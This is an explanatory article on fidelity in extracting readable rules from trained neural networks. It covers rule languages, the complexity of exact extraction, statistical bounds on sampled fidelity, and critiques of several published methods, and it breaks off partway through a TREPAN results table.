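# Fidelity in rule extraction from neural networks, and why exact extraction is computationally hard

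## Rule extraction and the background it needs

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into a set of if-then rules, a decision tree or a decision diagram that a person can read. The network is a function that takes a list of input values, such as a patient's sex, cholesterol level and test results, and returns a class, such as "disease" or "okay". Such functions are often accurate but usually hard to inspect. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons for translating them, including that users want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they rely on it, and that scientists hope to find relationships in the data that nobody had noticed.

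Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules and the network give the same output. Most methods aim for high fidelity on a sample of inputs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the results "empirical" surrogates, where a surrogate is a simpler model that imitates another. A "faithful" surrogate must match the original on every input in the domain, and exact extraction is rule extraction that guarantees this. Exact extraction is possible more often than one might expect, but it can require an enormous amount of computation, and stating that amount precisely takes some vocabulary from logic and complexity theory.

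### What a network computes

A feedforward network is a stack of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and turns the total into an output. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The simplest unit is the threshold neuron, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are also 0s and 1s, every such neuron computes a Boolean function, one that maps strings of 0s and 1s to 0 or 1, and so does a whole network of them. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a neuron that has three inputs and outputs 1 when

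1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Suppose the neuron is used to approve loans, and A means the applicant has a steady income, B means they have savings, and C means they have defaulted before. These three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
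| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The table shows that the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of three conditions hold (income, savings, no earlier default). The three are interchangeable, so income counts no more than savings, even though its weight is larger (1.15 against 0.95). Shi and colleagues also draw the same function with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1. A weight's effect depends on the threshold and on all the other weights.

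Networks of realistic size are even harder to understand. Craven points to the number of parameters, which was already in the hundreds or thousands for typical networks in 1996, and to the way hidden units (those between input and output) combine features, so that the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. Hidden units also do not usually correspond to concepts we can name. A concept that matters in the problem is often spread over many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

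### The languages of rules

A common target is a rule set in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is a collection of conjunctions with output 1 if any one of them holds. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the loan neuron becomes

(A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C).

Each conjunction is a rule that can be shown valid from the weights. For A ∧ ¬C, the sum is 1.15 when A = 1 and C = 0, and B can only raise it, so the output is 1 whatever B is. The rule fails without ¬C, because an applicant with income, no savings and a default scores 0.10. It also fails without A, because ¬C alone allows a sum of 0. Craven calls a valid rule maximally general when no condition can be dropped from it, and many extraction methods search for all such rules.

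A rule list is an ordered series in which the first rule that applies decides:

1. If A and B, output 1.
2. Otherwise, if neither A nor B, output 0.
3. Otherwise, if C, output 0.
4. Otherwise, output 1.

The order of the rules affects their meaning. "If C, output 0" is false on its own, since an applicant with income, savings and a default gets the loan. It is correct as line 3 because line 1 already covers that applicant.

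A decision tree is a branching series of tests. One such tree for the loan neuron tests A and then B. If they agree, it outputs their shared value without testing C. If they differ, it tests C and outputs the opposite of C's value. The full tree has five tests and six leaves, and its two tests of C are identical.

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) removes such duplicates. It is a decision tree with shared subtrees, in which every path tests the variables in the same order. Four tests are then enough:

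| Node | Test | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | node 2 | node 3 |
| 2 | B | output 0 | node 4 |
| 3 | B | node 4 | output 1 |
| 4 | C | output 1 | output 0 |

Sharing saves only one node here, but it can make the descriptions of larger functions much smaller. Shi and colleagues also value OBDDs because many questions about a function can be answered in time proportional to the size of its diagram.

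The shortest description of the loan neuron is the M-of-N rule 2-of-{A, B, ¬C}. An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, show a neuron whose four conjunctive rules combine into "3 of {B, C, D, not(E)}". Some neurons need a further condition alongside the M-of-N rule. Craven's example has five inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Its three conjunctive rules all contain the first input, so they shorten to "x₁, and at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, ¬x₅}". The fourth input drops out because its weight is 0.

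Rules can also be linear inequalities, which *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists as oblique rules. By that standard, the inequality that defines the loan neuron is already a rule with perfect fidelity and needs no extraction. Exactness is trivial if the rule language allows the network to be copied. It is a meaningful requirement only when the rules must also be in a language that people can read or a computer can query efficiently.

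An exact description in such a language always exists for a network with discrete inputs and discrete classes. Craven argues that because there are finitely many possible inputs, a finite set of rules can cover them all, if necessary with one rule per input. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes a type of network that can be read directly as a formula, attributes an "irreducible fidelity gap" to methods that work on ordinary trained networks. That claim is too strong for discrete inputs, where the gap can be reduced to zero and the obstacle is the computation required. Craven's argument does not cover continuous inputs, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most methods first divide the range of each such input into intervals.

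### Reading the weights or running the network

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces rule extraction to the "connectionist expert systems" of Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method to 1988. An expert system gives advice from a store of knowledge, which specialists traditionally supplied as hand-written rules. Gallant used a neural network as the store, and his program, MACIE, read the network's weights. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, remarks with some amusement that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules although its knowledge base contained none.

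The method bounded the effect of the unknown inputs. In Gallant's small example, each of three possible conclusions has its own weighted sum of inputs that are +1 or −1, and the program chooses the conclusion with the highest sum. With one of three inputs known, the sum so far is 4 for conclusion G3 and −3 for G2. The two unknown inputs can change the difference between them by at most 2, so G2 cannot have the highest sum, and the program discards it without the missing values. The proof that A ∧ ¬C suffices for a loan uses similar reasoning.

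Decompositional methods write rules for each unit in a network and then combine them. Towell and Shavlik describe a basic version, SUBSET. It first looks for sets of positively weighted inputs that are enough to reach the threshold. For each set, it then looks for negatively weighted inputs that would cancel it. On the loan neuron, A alone reaches 0.52, but C pulls the sum back below it, which gives the rule A ∧ ¬C. Likewise, B alone gives B ∧ ¬C. A and B together make 2.10, which C cannot cancel, so they give A ∧ B. These three rules form the DNF above.

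The number of sets to try can double with every additional input, so Towell and Shavlik capped the search and got about 300 rules in each of their two test problems from molecular biology. Their preferred method, MofN, groups inputs of similar weight and replaces each weight with its group's average. In the loan neuron, the weights 1.15 and 0.95 are close enough to merge under the setting they used, so both become 1.05, the same size as the weight on C. The resulting rule is 2-of-{A, B, ¬C}. Averaging does not change the function here, but it can in general, so MofN retrains the biases before it writes any rules.

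Both methods assume that each unit is close to fully on or fully off. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between. But the approach is still in use. For example, *Bern2Edge* (2026), a system for running models on small devices, extracts rules from a network's intermediate layers.

Pedagogical methods learn from a network's inputs and outputs without examining its internals. The standard example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree from training examples labeled with the class the network assigns, whether or not that class is correct. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data near the bottom of a tree, where few examples arrive. TREPAN generates new inputs that would reach such a branch and labels them using the network. In Craven and Shavlik's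 experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test.

Simpler versions don't use invented inputs. *ReasonX* (2026) shows how to train a tree at most three tests deep on a network's predictions for its training data, using a few lines of code. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves a population of rule sets toward agreement with the network. Eight runs would be enough to reveal the loan neuron's full behavior. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion cases, and a method that only samples them has no direct evidence about the cases it leaves out.

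Eclectic methods mix the two approaches by examining the network's units but writing rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Some methods are hard to classify. Zhou counts Thrun's validity interval analysis, from *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, as pedagogical, but Craven describes it as passing ranges of activation forward and backward through the network's units, which fits "eclectic" better. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a system for image networks that is also hard to classify, because its rules begin halfway through the network. Pixels would make useless conditions, so NeSyFOLD records which internal filters respond to each training image and learns rules about the filters, such as "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". For computational difficulty, the important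 distinction is whether a method has the weights or only query access, meaning that it can only run the network on chosen inputs.

### Four criteria for extracted rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the early techniques, introducing the labels decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic, and proposed four criteria for the quality of rules. As Zhou defines them, fidelity is agreement with the network on test examples, and accuracy is agreement with the correct answers on the same examples. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test examples the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

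That count is a rough proxy. The DNF of the loan neuron has three rules with two conditions each, and the M-of-N version has one rule with three conditions, but both describe the same function. The M-of-N version is smaller, but it would take an experiment to find out whether a loan officer finds it clearer.

### Satisfiability, NP and hardness

A truth table for three inputs has eight rows, which a person can check by hand. A table for 300 inputs has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a problem of that size is practical to solve only if some procedure avoids going through every row. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the worst-case time to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, that is, within a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. Trying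 all rows takes exponential time, because each further input doubles the number of rows.

The central example is satisfiability, or SAT: given a logical formula, is there a way to set its variables that makes it true? The loan neuron supplies a small instance. It outputs 0 exactly when all three of its DNF rules fail, which is to say when

(¬A ∨ ¬B) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (¬B ∨ C)

is true. Setting A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1 satisfies the formula, as a glance at each bracket confirms. Now add two more requirements, (A ∨ B) and ¬C. With C = 0 the second bracket forces A = 0 and the third forces B = 0, which contradicts A ∨ B. The longer formula is unsatisfiable.

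A "yes" answer to SAT therefore always has a short proof, namely the satisfying values. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding that evidence may be harder. The contradiction above proved a "no" answer in two steps, but no known kind of proof stays short for every unsatisfiable formula.

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP and contains the problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof. One such problem is whether a rule set outputs 1 on every input, since a single input with output 0 proves the answer is "no". Another is whether two descriptions agree on every input, provided that both are quick to evaluate, because one input on which they differ is enough to prove they disagree.

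Researchers compare problems by reduction, a fast translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The loan example contains a reduction that works for any formula built, like the one above, as an "and" of brackets. It replaces each bracket with its negation, which is a conjunction, so (¬A ∨ C) becomes A ∧ ¬C. These conjunctions form a rule set that outputs 0 for some input if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The rewriting takes hardly longer than reading the formula, so a fast test for whether a rule set ever outputs 0 would also give a fast test for SAT.

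A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, and the reduction just given shows that deciding whether a DNF rule set ever outputs 0 is NP-complete too. Deciding the opposite, whether the rule set always outputs 1, is coNP-complete, meaning that the problem is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these three problems would make P equal to NP.

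Hardness results are therefore conditional on P and NP being different. Most researchers believe they are, but Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reported on 25 November 2026 that nobody had proved it since the question was posed in 1971. Three days later Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumors of unpublished AI results, but there was still no public solution. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. Programs called SAT solvers can solve many large formulas that come up in practice, and Shi and colleagues point out that such a solver can compute how many input values have to change before a classifier's decision flips.

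## How fidelity is measured

Fidelity is a probability, so it depends on how the inputs are distributed. Let N be a network, R a rule set and D a probability distribution over inputs. Then

fidelity(R, N; D) = Pr[R(x) = N(x)], where x is a random input from D.

One minus this number is the disagreement rate. Most researchers take D to be a random pick from a finite list of examples, so the probability is the percentage of those examples on which the network and the extracted rules agree. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) use the test set as that list when they extract decision trees from networks in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*.

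The percentage means little until D is known. The loan neuron computes 2-of-{A, B, ¬C}, where A stands for income, B for savings and C for an earlier default. The table below shows how often two simpler rules agree with it under three distributions. The middle column assumes that A and B are each true with probability 1/2 and that all three inputs are independent.

| Rule for approval | All 8 cases equally likely | 10% have defaulted | Nobody has defaulted |
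|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 75% (6 of 8) | 95% | 100% |
| (A or B) and not C | 87.5% (7 of 8) | 97.5% | 100% |

Both rules disagree with the neuron only on applicants who have defaulted. "A or B" approves defaulters who have only income or only savings, whom the neuron rejects. The second rule rejects defaulters who have both, whom the neuron approves. A lender whose records contain no defaulters would measure perfect fidelity for both rules. If the next applicants were all defaulters with an income and no savings, the fidelity of "A or B" on them would be zero.

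Rules can also have high fidelity without using the same inputs as the network. Suppose that in some town everyone with an income has savings and no one else does. Then the rules "A" and "B" each have a fidelity of 100%, though the neuron has substantial weights on all three inputs. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods for explaining random forests, which are large collections of decision trees rather than networks. It measures agreement with the forest's predictions on test data separately from agreement on the variables used. For classification, a method that builds a rule list did best overall on the benchmark data. But in the simulations, a method that picks the most typical tree in the forest came closest to the forest's use of variables.

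### Which inputs to test on

High fidelity is easiest to get on the data used to build the rules. A list with one rule per training example agrees with the network on all of them but may be useless on other data. Careful researchers therefore measure agreement on held-out examples. *ReasonX*, for instance, reports a fidelity of 0.921 on held-out data for a decision tree that imitates XGBoost, a model made of many trees. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be more complicated.

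Held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same gaps. If a lender's records contain no defaulters, a test set drawn from those records won't contain any either.

An alternative is to count every possible input equally. This covers the gaps, but it also gives weight to combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant patient recorded as male. With many input variables, such cases can make up most of the domain, and a rule set could then score well on average while failing on the patients a hospital sees. Only rules that agree with the network on every input avoid this problem, because their fidelity is 100% under every D. Establishing such agreement requires checking every input or proving it, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) treats such checks as formal decision problems.

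The choice of inputs also affects which rules a method finds. *NeuroRule* tests extraction without the original patient data by drawing random values within each feature's range, labelling them with the network, and evolving rules on the results. On one version of a breast cancer dataset, the share of real patients that the rules classified correctly fell from 0.899 to 0.824. The paper suggests that the network may be unreliable in regions where it saw little training data, and that random inputs shift the search towards copying it there. The paper does not report how often the finished rules agree with the network. It calls this agreement "accuracy" when describing the search, but its results tables give accuracy on the medical task.

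*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts logic programs from networks and infers high fidelity from the accuracy of its rules, but that accuracy does not show how often the rules match the network.

### Agreement near one input, and agreement on scores

Some methods try to imitate the network only near a single input. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. Here D consists of these altered copies, and the researcher chooses how far they spread from the input.

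These methods usually compare scores instead of labels. A score is a number that the network computes before it picks a class, such as a probability of disease. The network and the surrogate can agree on one without agreeing on the other. With a cut-off of 0.5, a network score of 0.51 and a surrogate score of 0.49 are almost equal but give different labels, while scores of 0.51 and 0.99 are far apart but give the same label. Label fidelity depends on the cut-off, so a hospital that starts to act on probabilities above 0.3 can no longer rely on label fidelity measured at 0.5.

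A common measure for scores is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the two scores. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) computed it over a cloud of 50,000 artificial points around each input. In one test, on a network with three hidden layers and a wine dataset with 13 features, LIME's average error was 0.064 for a cloud of width 0.1, 0.219 for a width of 0.5, and 0.811 for a width of 4. A surrogate that always answered 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, because a probability is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5. Even at LIME's default width, about 2.7 for this dataset, its error was 0.499, barely below that bound. The paper's own method, which uses a piecewise linear model instead of a linear one and samples closer to the input, did much better, but its error also grew, from 0.008 at the smallest width to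 0.203 at the largest. A local fidelity figure is therefore incomplete unless the width is given, just as a global one is incomplete unless the distribution is given.

RMSE also needs a point of comparison, because an error of 0.05 is poor if the network's score hardly changes in the region. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use the coefficient of determination instead:

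R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between network and surrogate) / (sum of squared differences between network and its own average).

A surrogate that copies the network's scores exactly gets an R² of 1. One that always outputs the network's average score gets 0, and anything worse gets a negative value. An RMSE of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.96 if the network's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, but 0 if the standard deviation is 0.05. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos average R² over all test inputs. Since R² has no lower limit, a few inputs with very bad surrogates can lower this average a lot.

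### When one class dominates

A fidelity score based on label agreement needs a baseline. Suppose a network screens 1,000 payments for fraud and flags 20. The rule "never flag anything" agrees with the network on the other 980, so its fidelity is 98%. A second rule flags 20 payments, 10 of which the network also flagged. It disagrees with the network on 20 payments, 10 that only the network flagged and 10 that only the rule flagged, so its fidelity is also 98%. The scores are equal even though only the second rule has captured something about how the network detects fraud.

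| Measure | Never flag | Flag 20, with 10 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 98% | 98% |
| Fidelity on payments the network flags | 0% | 50% |
| Fidelity on payments it does not flag | 100% | 99% |
| Average of the two classes | 50% | 74.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

Per-class fidelity, in the second and third rows, is the most informative of these measures, because it shows where the rules fail. Averaging over the classes gives a single number in which rare classes count as much as common ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If p is the observed agreement, and q is the agreement to expect from two models that hand out labels independently but with the same frequencies as the real ones, then

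κ = (p − q) / (1 − q).

For the rule that never flags, q is 0.98, the same as p, so kappa is 0. For the other rule, q is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.0392. The rule achieves about half of that, which makes kappa about 0.5.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) includes kappa in an unusually strict test. The researchers studied large pretrained networks that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of further rows. For each network they proposed a simple surrogate, such as a vote among the labelled rows with weights taken from one of the network's layers. They call a surrogate faithful if, on held-out data, kappa is at least 0.8, its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's, and its probabilities correlate with the network's at 0.85 or higher. It must also pass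 an experiment that keeps only the parts of the network that the surrogate refers to. A kappa of 0.8 corresponds to 90% agreement when two classes are equally common, but in the fraud example it would require more than 99%. The surrogates for two of the networks, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, passed the test on 40 and 43 of 49 datasets, respectively. The surrogate for a third, Mitra, had a correlation of 0.89 but failed because its accuracy was 4.5 points below the network's.

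The correlation is not enough without the other conditions. A surrogate whose probabilities were always half the network's would have a correlation of 1, but with two classes and a cut-off of 0.5 it would never predict the positive class.

### What a sample can certify

Suppose a researcher tests the rules on m inputs and finds no disagreement at all. How large could the true disagreement rate still be?

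Call the true rate ε. A single random input from D shows no disagreement with probability 1 − ε, so m independent inputs all show none with probability (1 − ε)^m. This is at most e^(−εm), because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε). If ε were greater than ln(1/δ)/m, then e^(−εm) would be less than δ, and a clean sample would be an unlikely piece of luck. So with confidence 1 − δ,

ε ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

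For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/m. If the network and the extracted rules agree on all of 3,000 sampled inputs, we can be 95% confident that their disagreement rate is at most about 0.1%.

That bound is strong evidence for many purposes, and it does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, but it is far from showing perfect fidelity. With 30 binary inputs and a uniform distribution, a disagreement rate of 0.1% allows about a million disagreements among the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) cases. To rule out a single disagreement by random sampling, the researcher would have to push the bound below 1 in 1.07 billion, which takes about 3.2 billion draws. Testing every input once would take about a third as many evaluations.

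Small test sets give much weaker guarantees. Schaaf and colleagues' test split of the Iris dataset, which covers 150 flowers, has only 30 examples. Perfect agreement on those 30 would be compatible with a disagreement rate of 10%. They also report a fidelity of 1.00 for some small trees on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, where the test split is a fifth of the data, or about 1,600 examples. If there were no disagreements, the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be just under 0.2%. But the reported fidelity is an average rounded to two decimals, so there could have been as many as eight disagreements per test set on average.

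If the sample contains disagreements, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ, the true disagreement rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). On 1,000 held-out examples, the extra term is about 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a measured fidelity of 92% supports a claim that the true fidelity is at least about 88%.

Both bounds assume that the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution of interest, so after 3,000 tests without a disagreement on last year's applicants, neither applies to a different population next year. They also assume that the researcher fixed the rules before looking at the test results. If the researcher tries ten rule sets on the same sample and keeps one without disagreements, any of the ten could have passed by luck, so the bound becomes ln(10/δ)/m. For 3,000 draws, that is 0.18% instead of 0.1%.

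Researchers can also raise fidelity by changing the network. Schaaf and colleagues added a penalty during training that favours networks with few connections, because small trees can imitate these more easily. On a dataset about diabetes patients, as the penalty increased, the average number of tests on a path through the tree fell from 57 to 3.9 and fidelity rose from 0.96 to 1.00. Fidelity rose partly because the network had become simpler, so fidelity figures for different networks are not a fair comparison of extraction methods, even on the same data.

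### Recent figures for graph networks

Graph neural networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a fidelity figure can depend on which version of the rules one evaluates. An earlier method, GraphTrail, writes logical formulas over internal "concepts" and then illustrates each concept with a fragment of a molecule. Geng and colleagues evaluated these formulas on BBBP, a dataset about which molecules pass from the blood into the brain. Fidelity was 97.17% when they used the internal concepts, but 50.00% when they applied the rules in the form a reader sees, by searching each test molecule for the fragments.

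The cause was a programming error in GraphTrail that attached atom types to the wrong places. None of the fragments for BBBP was chemically valid, so no molecules matched them, and the rules put every molecule in the same class. The score was exactly 50% because Geng and colleagues weight fidelity to compensate for unequal class sizes. When two classes have equal total weight, a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%, like "never flag" in the fraud example. Unweighted fidelity could have made the failure look much milder.

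Geng and colleagues' own method, LogicXGNN, describes each node by the shape of its surroundings and by whether certain internal values of the network exceed a threshold. It then learns decision trees over these descriptions, and more trees to translate the descriptions into properties of the input. Its weighted fidelity on test graphs ranged from 73.81% to 85.32% on five standard datasets. These are the best results across several tree depths, so they are somewhat inflated if the researchers chose the depth on the test graphs. On a larger dataset about users of the streaming site Twitch, fidelity was 59.71%, and three runs listed in an appendix gave between 55.0% and 57.8%. These results are not far above the 50% that a constant answer would score with two classes.

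In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (August 2026) compare LogicXGNN with their own method, AXSGC, on classifying single nodes instead of whole graphs. In three of their four datasets, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the features are the words in each paper. The network is a simple graph convolution (SGC), which combines each paper's word features with those of papers up to two citations away, then applies a linear classifier.

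AXSGC first computes an explanation for every node. It starts with all the words present in the paper and its neighbourhood, and drops them one at a time as long as the remaining words guarantee the network's prediction, whether or not the dropped words are present. Because the classifier is linear, the worst case over the dropped words is easy to calculate, as in Gallant's expert system. The method then records which words survived and how many citations away they were, and trains a decision tree on these records to reproduce the network's predictions. Each path through the tree becomes a rule. Both methods used trees at most 12 tests deep.

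| Dataset | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

AXSGC appears to be both more faithful and more compact on all three citation datasets, but its fidelity may have been measured on nodes used to train the tree. Cavalcante and Rocha define fidelity as agreement on test nodes, but they train the tree on a table with a row for every node in the graph and describe no held-out portion for this step.

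The other problem would remain even with a clean split. AXSGC's rules test whether a word survived in the explanation, not whether it occurs in the paper. The method keeps just enough words to guarantee the class the network predicted, so the surviving words are a clue to the prediction. Anyone applying the rules to a new paper would first have to run the network and compute an explanation from its prediction, so they would already know what the network predicts. The median explanation on PubMed contains 292 word occurrences, so nobody would do this by hand. The 90.7% fidelity on Cora shows that the tree can usually recover the prediction from evidence selected using that prediction, but not that a person with the 77 rules and the text of the papers could predict the network's output as often.

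The PubMed row needs particular caution. Cavalcante and Rocha list the network's accuracy as 99.9% there, the same as the fidelity, but 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer, and they do not explain the difference. Their headline improvement of 30.2 percentage points over LogicXGNN also comes from PubMed. The next largest gain is 12.1 points, on Cora.

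## Fidelity and accuracy on the original task

Extracted rules can have high fidelity and still give wrong answers, because networks make mistakes. Suppose the loan neuron rejects an applicant who has an income, no savings and an earlier default, but who would have repaid. A rule set that also rejects the applicant repeats the network's mistake, and correcting the mistake lowers the rule set's fidelity.

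### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou used this observation to criticize the four criteria of Andrews and colleagues, which require both fidelity and accuracy. He had run into the problem with an algorithm that he and two colleagues had published a year earlier. Depending on its settings, the algorithm could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, and the criteria gave no reason to prefer either.

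Zhou's argument starts from a test input t on which the network's answer N(t) differs from the correct answer h(t). Setting the rules' answer R(t) to N(t) lowers their accuracy, while setting it to h(t) lowers their fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity give the same answers as the network, so their accuracy must equal the network's. Rules that were more accurate than the network must therefore lose accuracy to reach perfect fidelity. He calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma.

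The argument is correct, but it applies only to inputs that the network gets wrong. Where the network is right, the rules are right exactly when they match it. The rules are often less accurate than the network, and in that case perfect fidelity would make them more accurate.

Zhou argues that the dilemma arose because researchers had confused two goals. The first, rule extraction *using* neural networks, aims to produce an accurate, readable classifier. The network is only a tool for finding it, so Zhou would drop fidelity and keep the other three criteria. The second, rule extraction *for* neural networks, aims to understand how a particular trained network works, so he would keep fidelity and drop accuracy. He even considers it undesirable for such rules to be more accurate than the network, because they then don't show how the network behaves.

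### How far the two measures can differ

Fidelity and accuracy constrain each other. For two classes, the constraints follow from sorting the test inputs into four groups. Each letter is the share of inputs in one group, so the letters add up to 1.

| | Rules right | Rules wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | a | b |
| Network wrong | c | d |

The network's accuracy is a + b, and the rules' accuracy is a + c. With two classes, fidelity is a + d, because each input has only one wrong label, so the network and the rules agree whenever both are wrong.

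The difference between the two accuracies is c − b, and the disagreement rate is b + c. Since neither b nor c can be negative, the difference is never larger than the disagreement rate:

|accuracy of rules − accuracy of network| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

Adding the two accuracies gives 2a + b + c. Subtracting 1, which is a + b + c + d, leaves a − d. This is at most a + d, so

fidelity ≥ accuracy of rules + accuracy of network − 1.

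Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 inputs, and the rules extracted from it agree with it on 95. The rules are right on 85 inputs if all five disagreements fall where the network was right, and on 95 if all five fall where it was wrong. Rules with 95% fidelity to this network can therefore be anywhere from 85% to 95% accurate.

Suppose two binary classifiers are each right on 90 of 100 inputs. If they make their ten mistakes on different inputs, they agree on only 80. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on all 100. If their mistakes are statistically independent, they are both right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Two good classifiers can therefore agree on most inputs even if neither has learned anything from the other.

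Both inequalities also hold for more than two classes, where two wrong answers may differ. With exactly two classes there is also an equation for the share of inputs on which both models are wrong:

d = (fidelity + 1 − accuracy of rules − accuracy of network) / 2.

It makes it possible to work out from published averages how many of a network's mistakes the extracted rules repeat.

### TREPAN

TREPAN, a mid-1990s method that trains a decision tree on the network's answers, is a good test case because Craven and Shavlik, who developed it, reported both fidelity and accuracy. They designed it to place a limited number of tests where they improve fidelity the most.

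The algorithm starts with a single leaf and keeps a queue of leaves that it could split. For each one it estimates the share of inputs that reach the leaf and the fidelity of the tree on those inputs, and it gives the leaf the priority

reach × (1 − fidelity).

A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and has 90% fidelity gets a priority of 0.04. One that receives 5% of inputs and has 50% fidelity gets 0.025, so TREPAN splits the first leaf, even though the tree is much less faithful at the second.

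To split a leaf, TREPAN first finds the best test on a single feature. It then tries to extend this to an M-of-N test by adding conditions one at a time. Each time, it can keep M the same, which makes the test easier to pass, or raise M by one, which makes it harder.

TREPAN generates inputs for a leaf by drawing feature values at random from distributions estimated on the training data, subject to the tests on the path to that leaf. It does not allow the same feature to appear in two M-of-N tests on one path, because otherwise finding an input that reaches the leaf could require solving a hard satisfiability problem.

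TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when there is enough evidence that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. Craven's thesis gives a formula for this, by which 52 inputs in a row with the same label are enough for 95% confidence that at least 95% of the leaf's inputs belong to that class. The user also sets a maximum tree size, which was 15 tests in the first study and 31 in the thesis.

Craven's thesis compares TREPAN with two programs that learn trees directly from the correct labels. C4.5, a standard program by Ross Quinlan, tests one feature at a time. ID2-of-3+, Craven's improved version of an older program, uses M-of-N tests, so comparing TREPAN with it shows how much of any advantage comes from those tests alone. The six tasks were to find protein-coding regions in bacterial DNA, diagnose heart disease, predict which syllables of English words are stressed, recognize promoters (DNA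 sequences where the copying of a gene begins), diagnose faults in telephone lines, and guess the party of members of Congress from their votes. For the telephone task, TREPAN imitated ensembles of 20 networks rather than single ones.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
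| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 96.0% |
| Word stress | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
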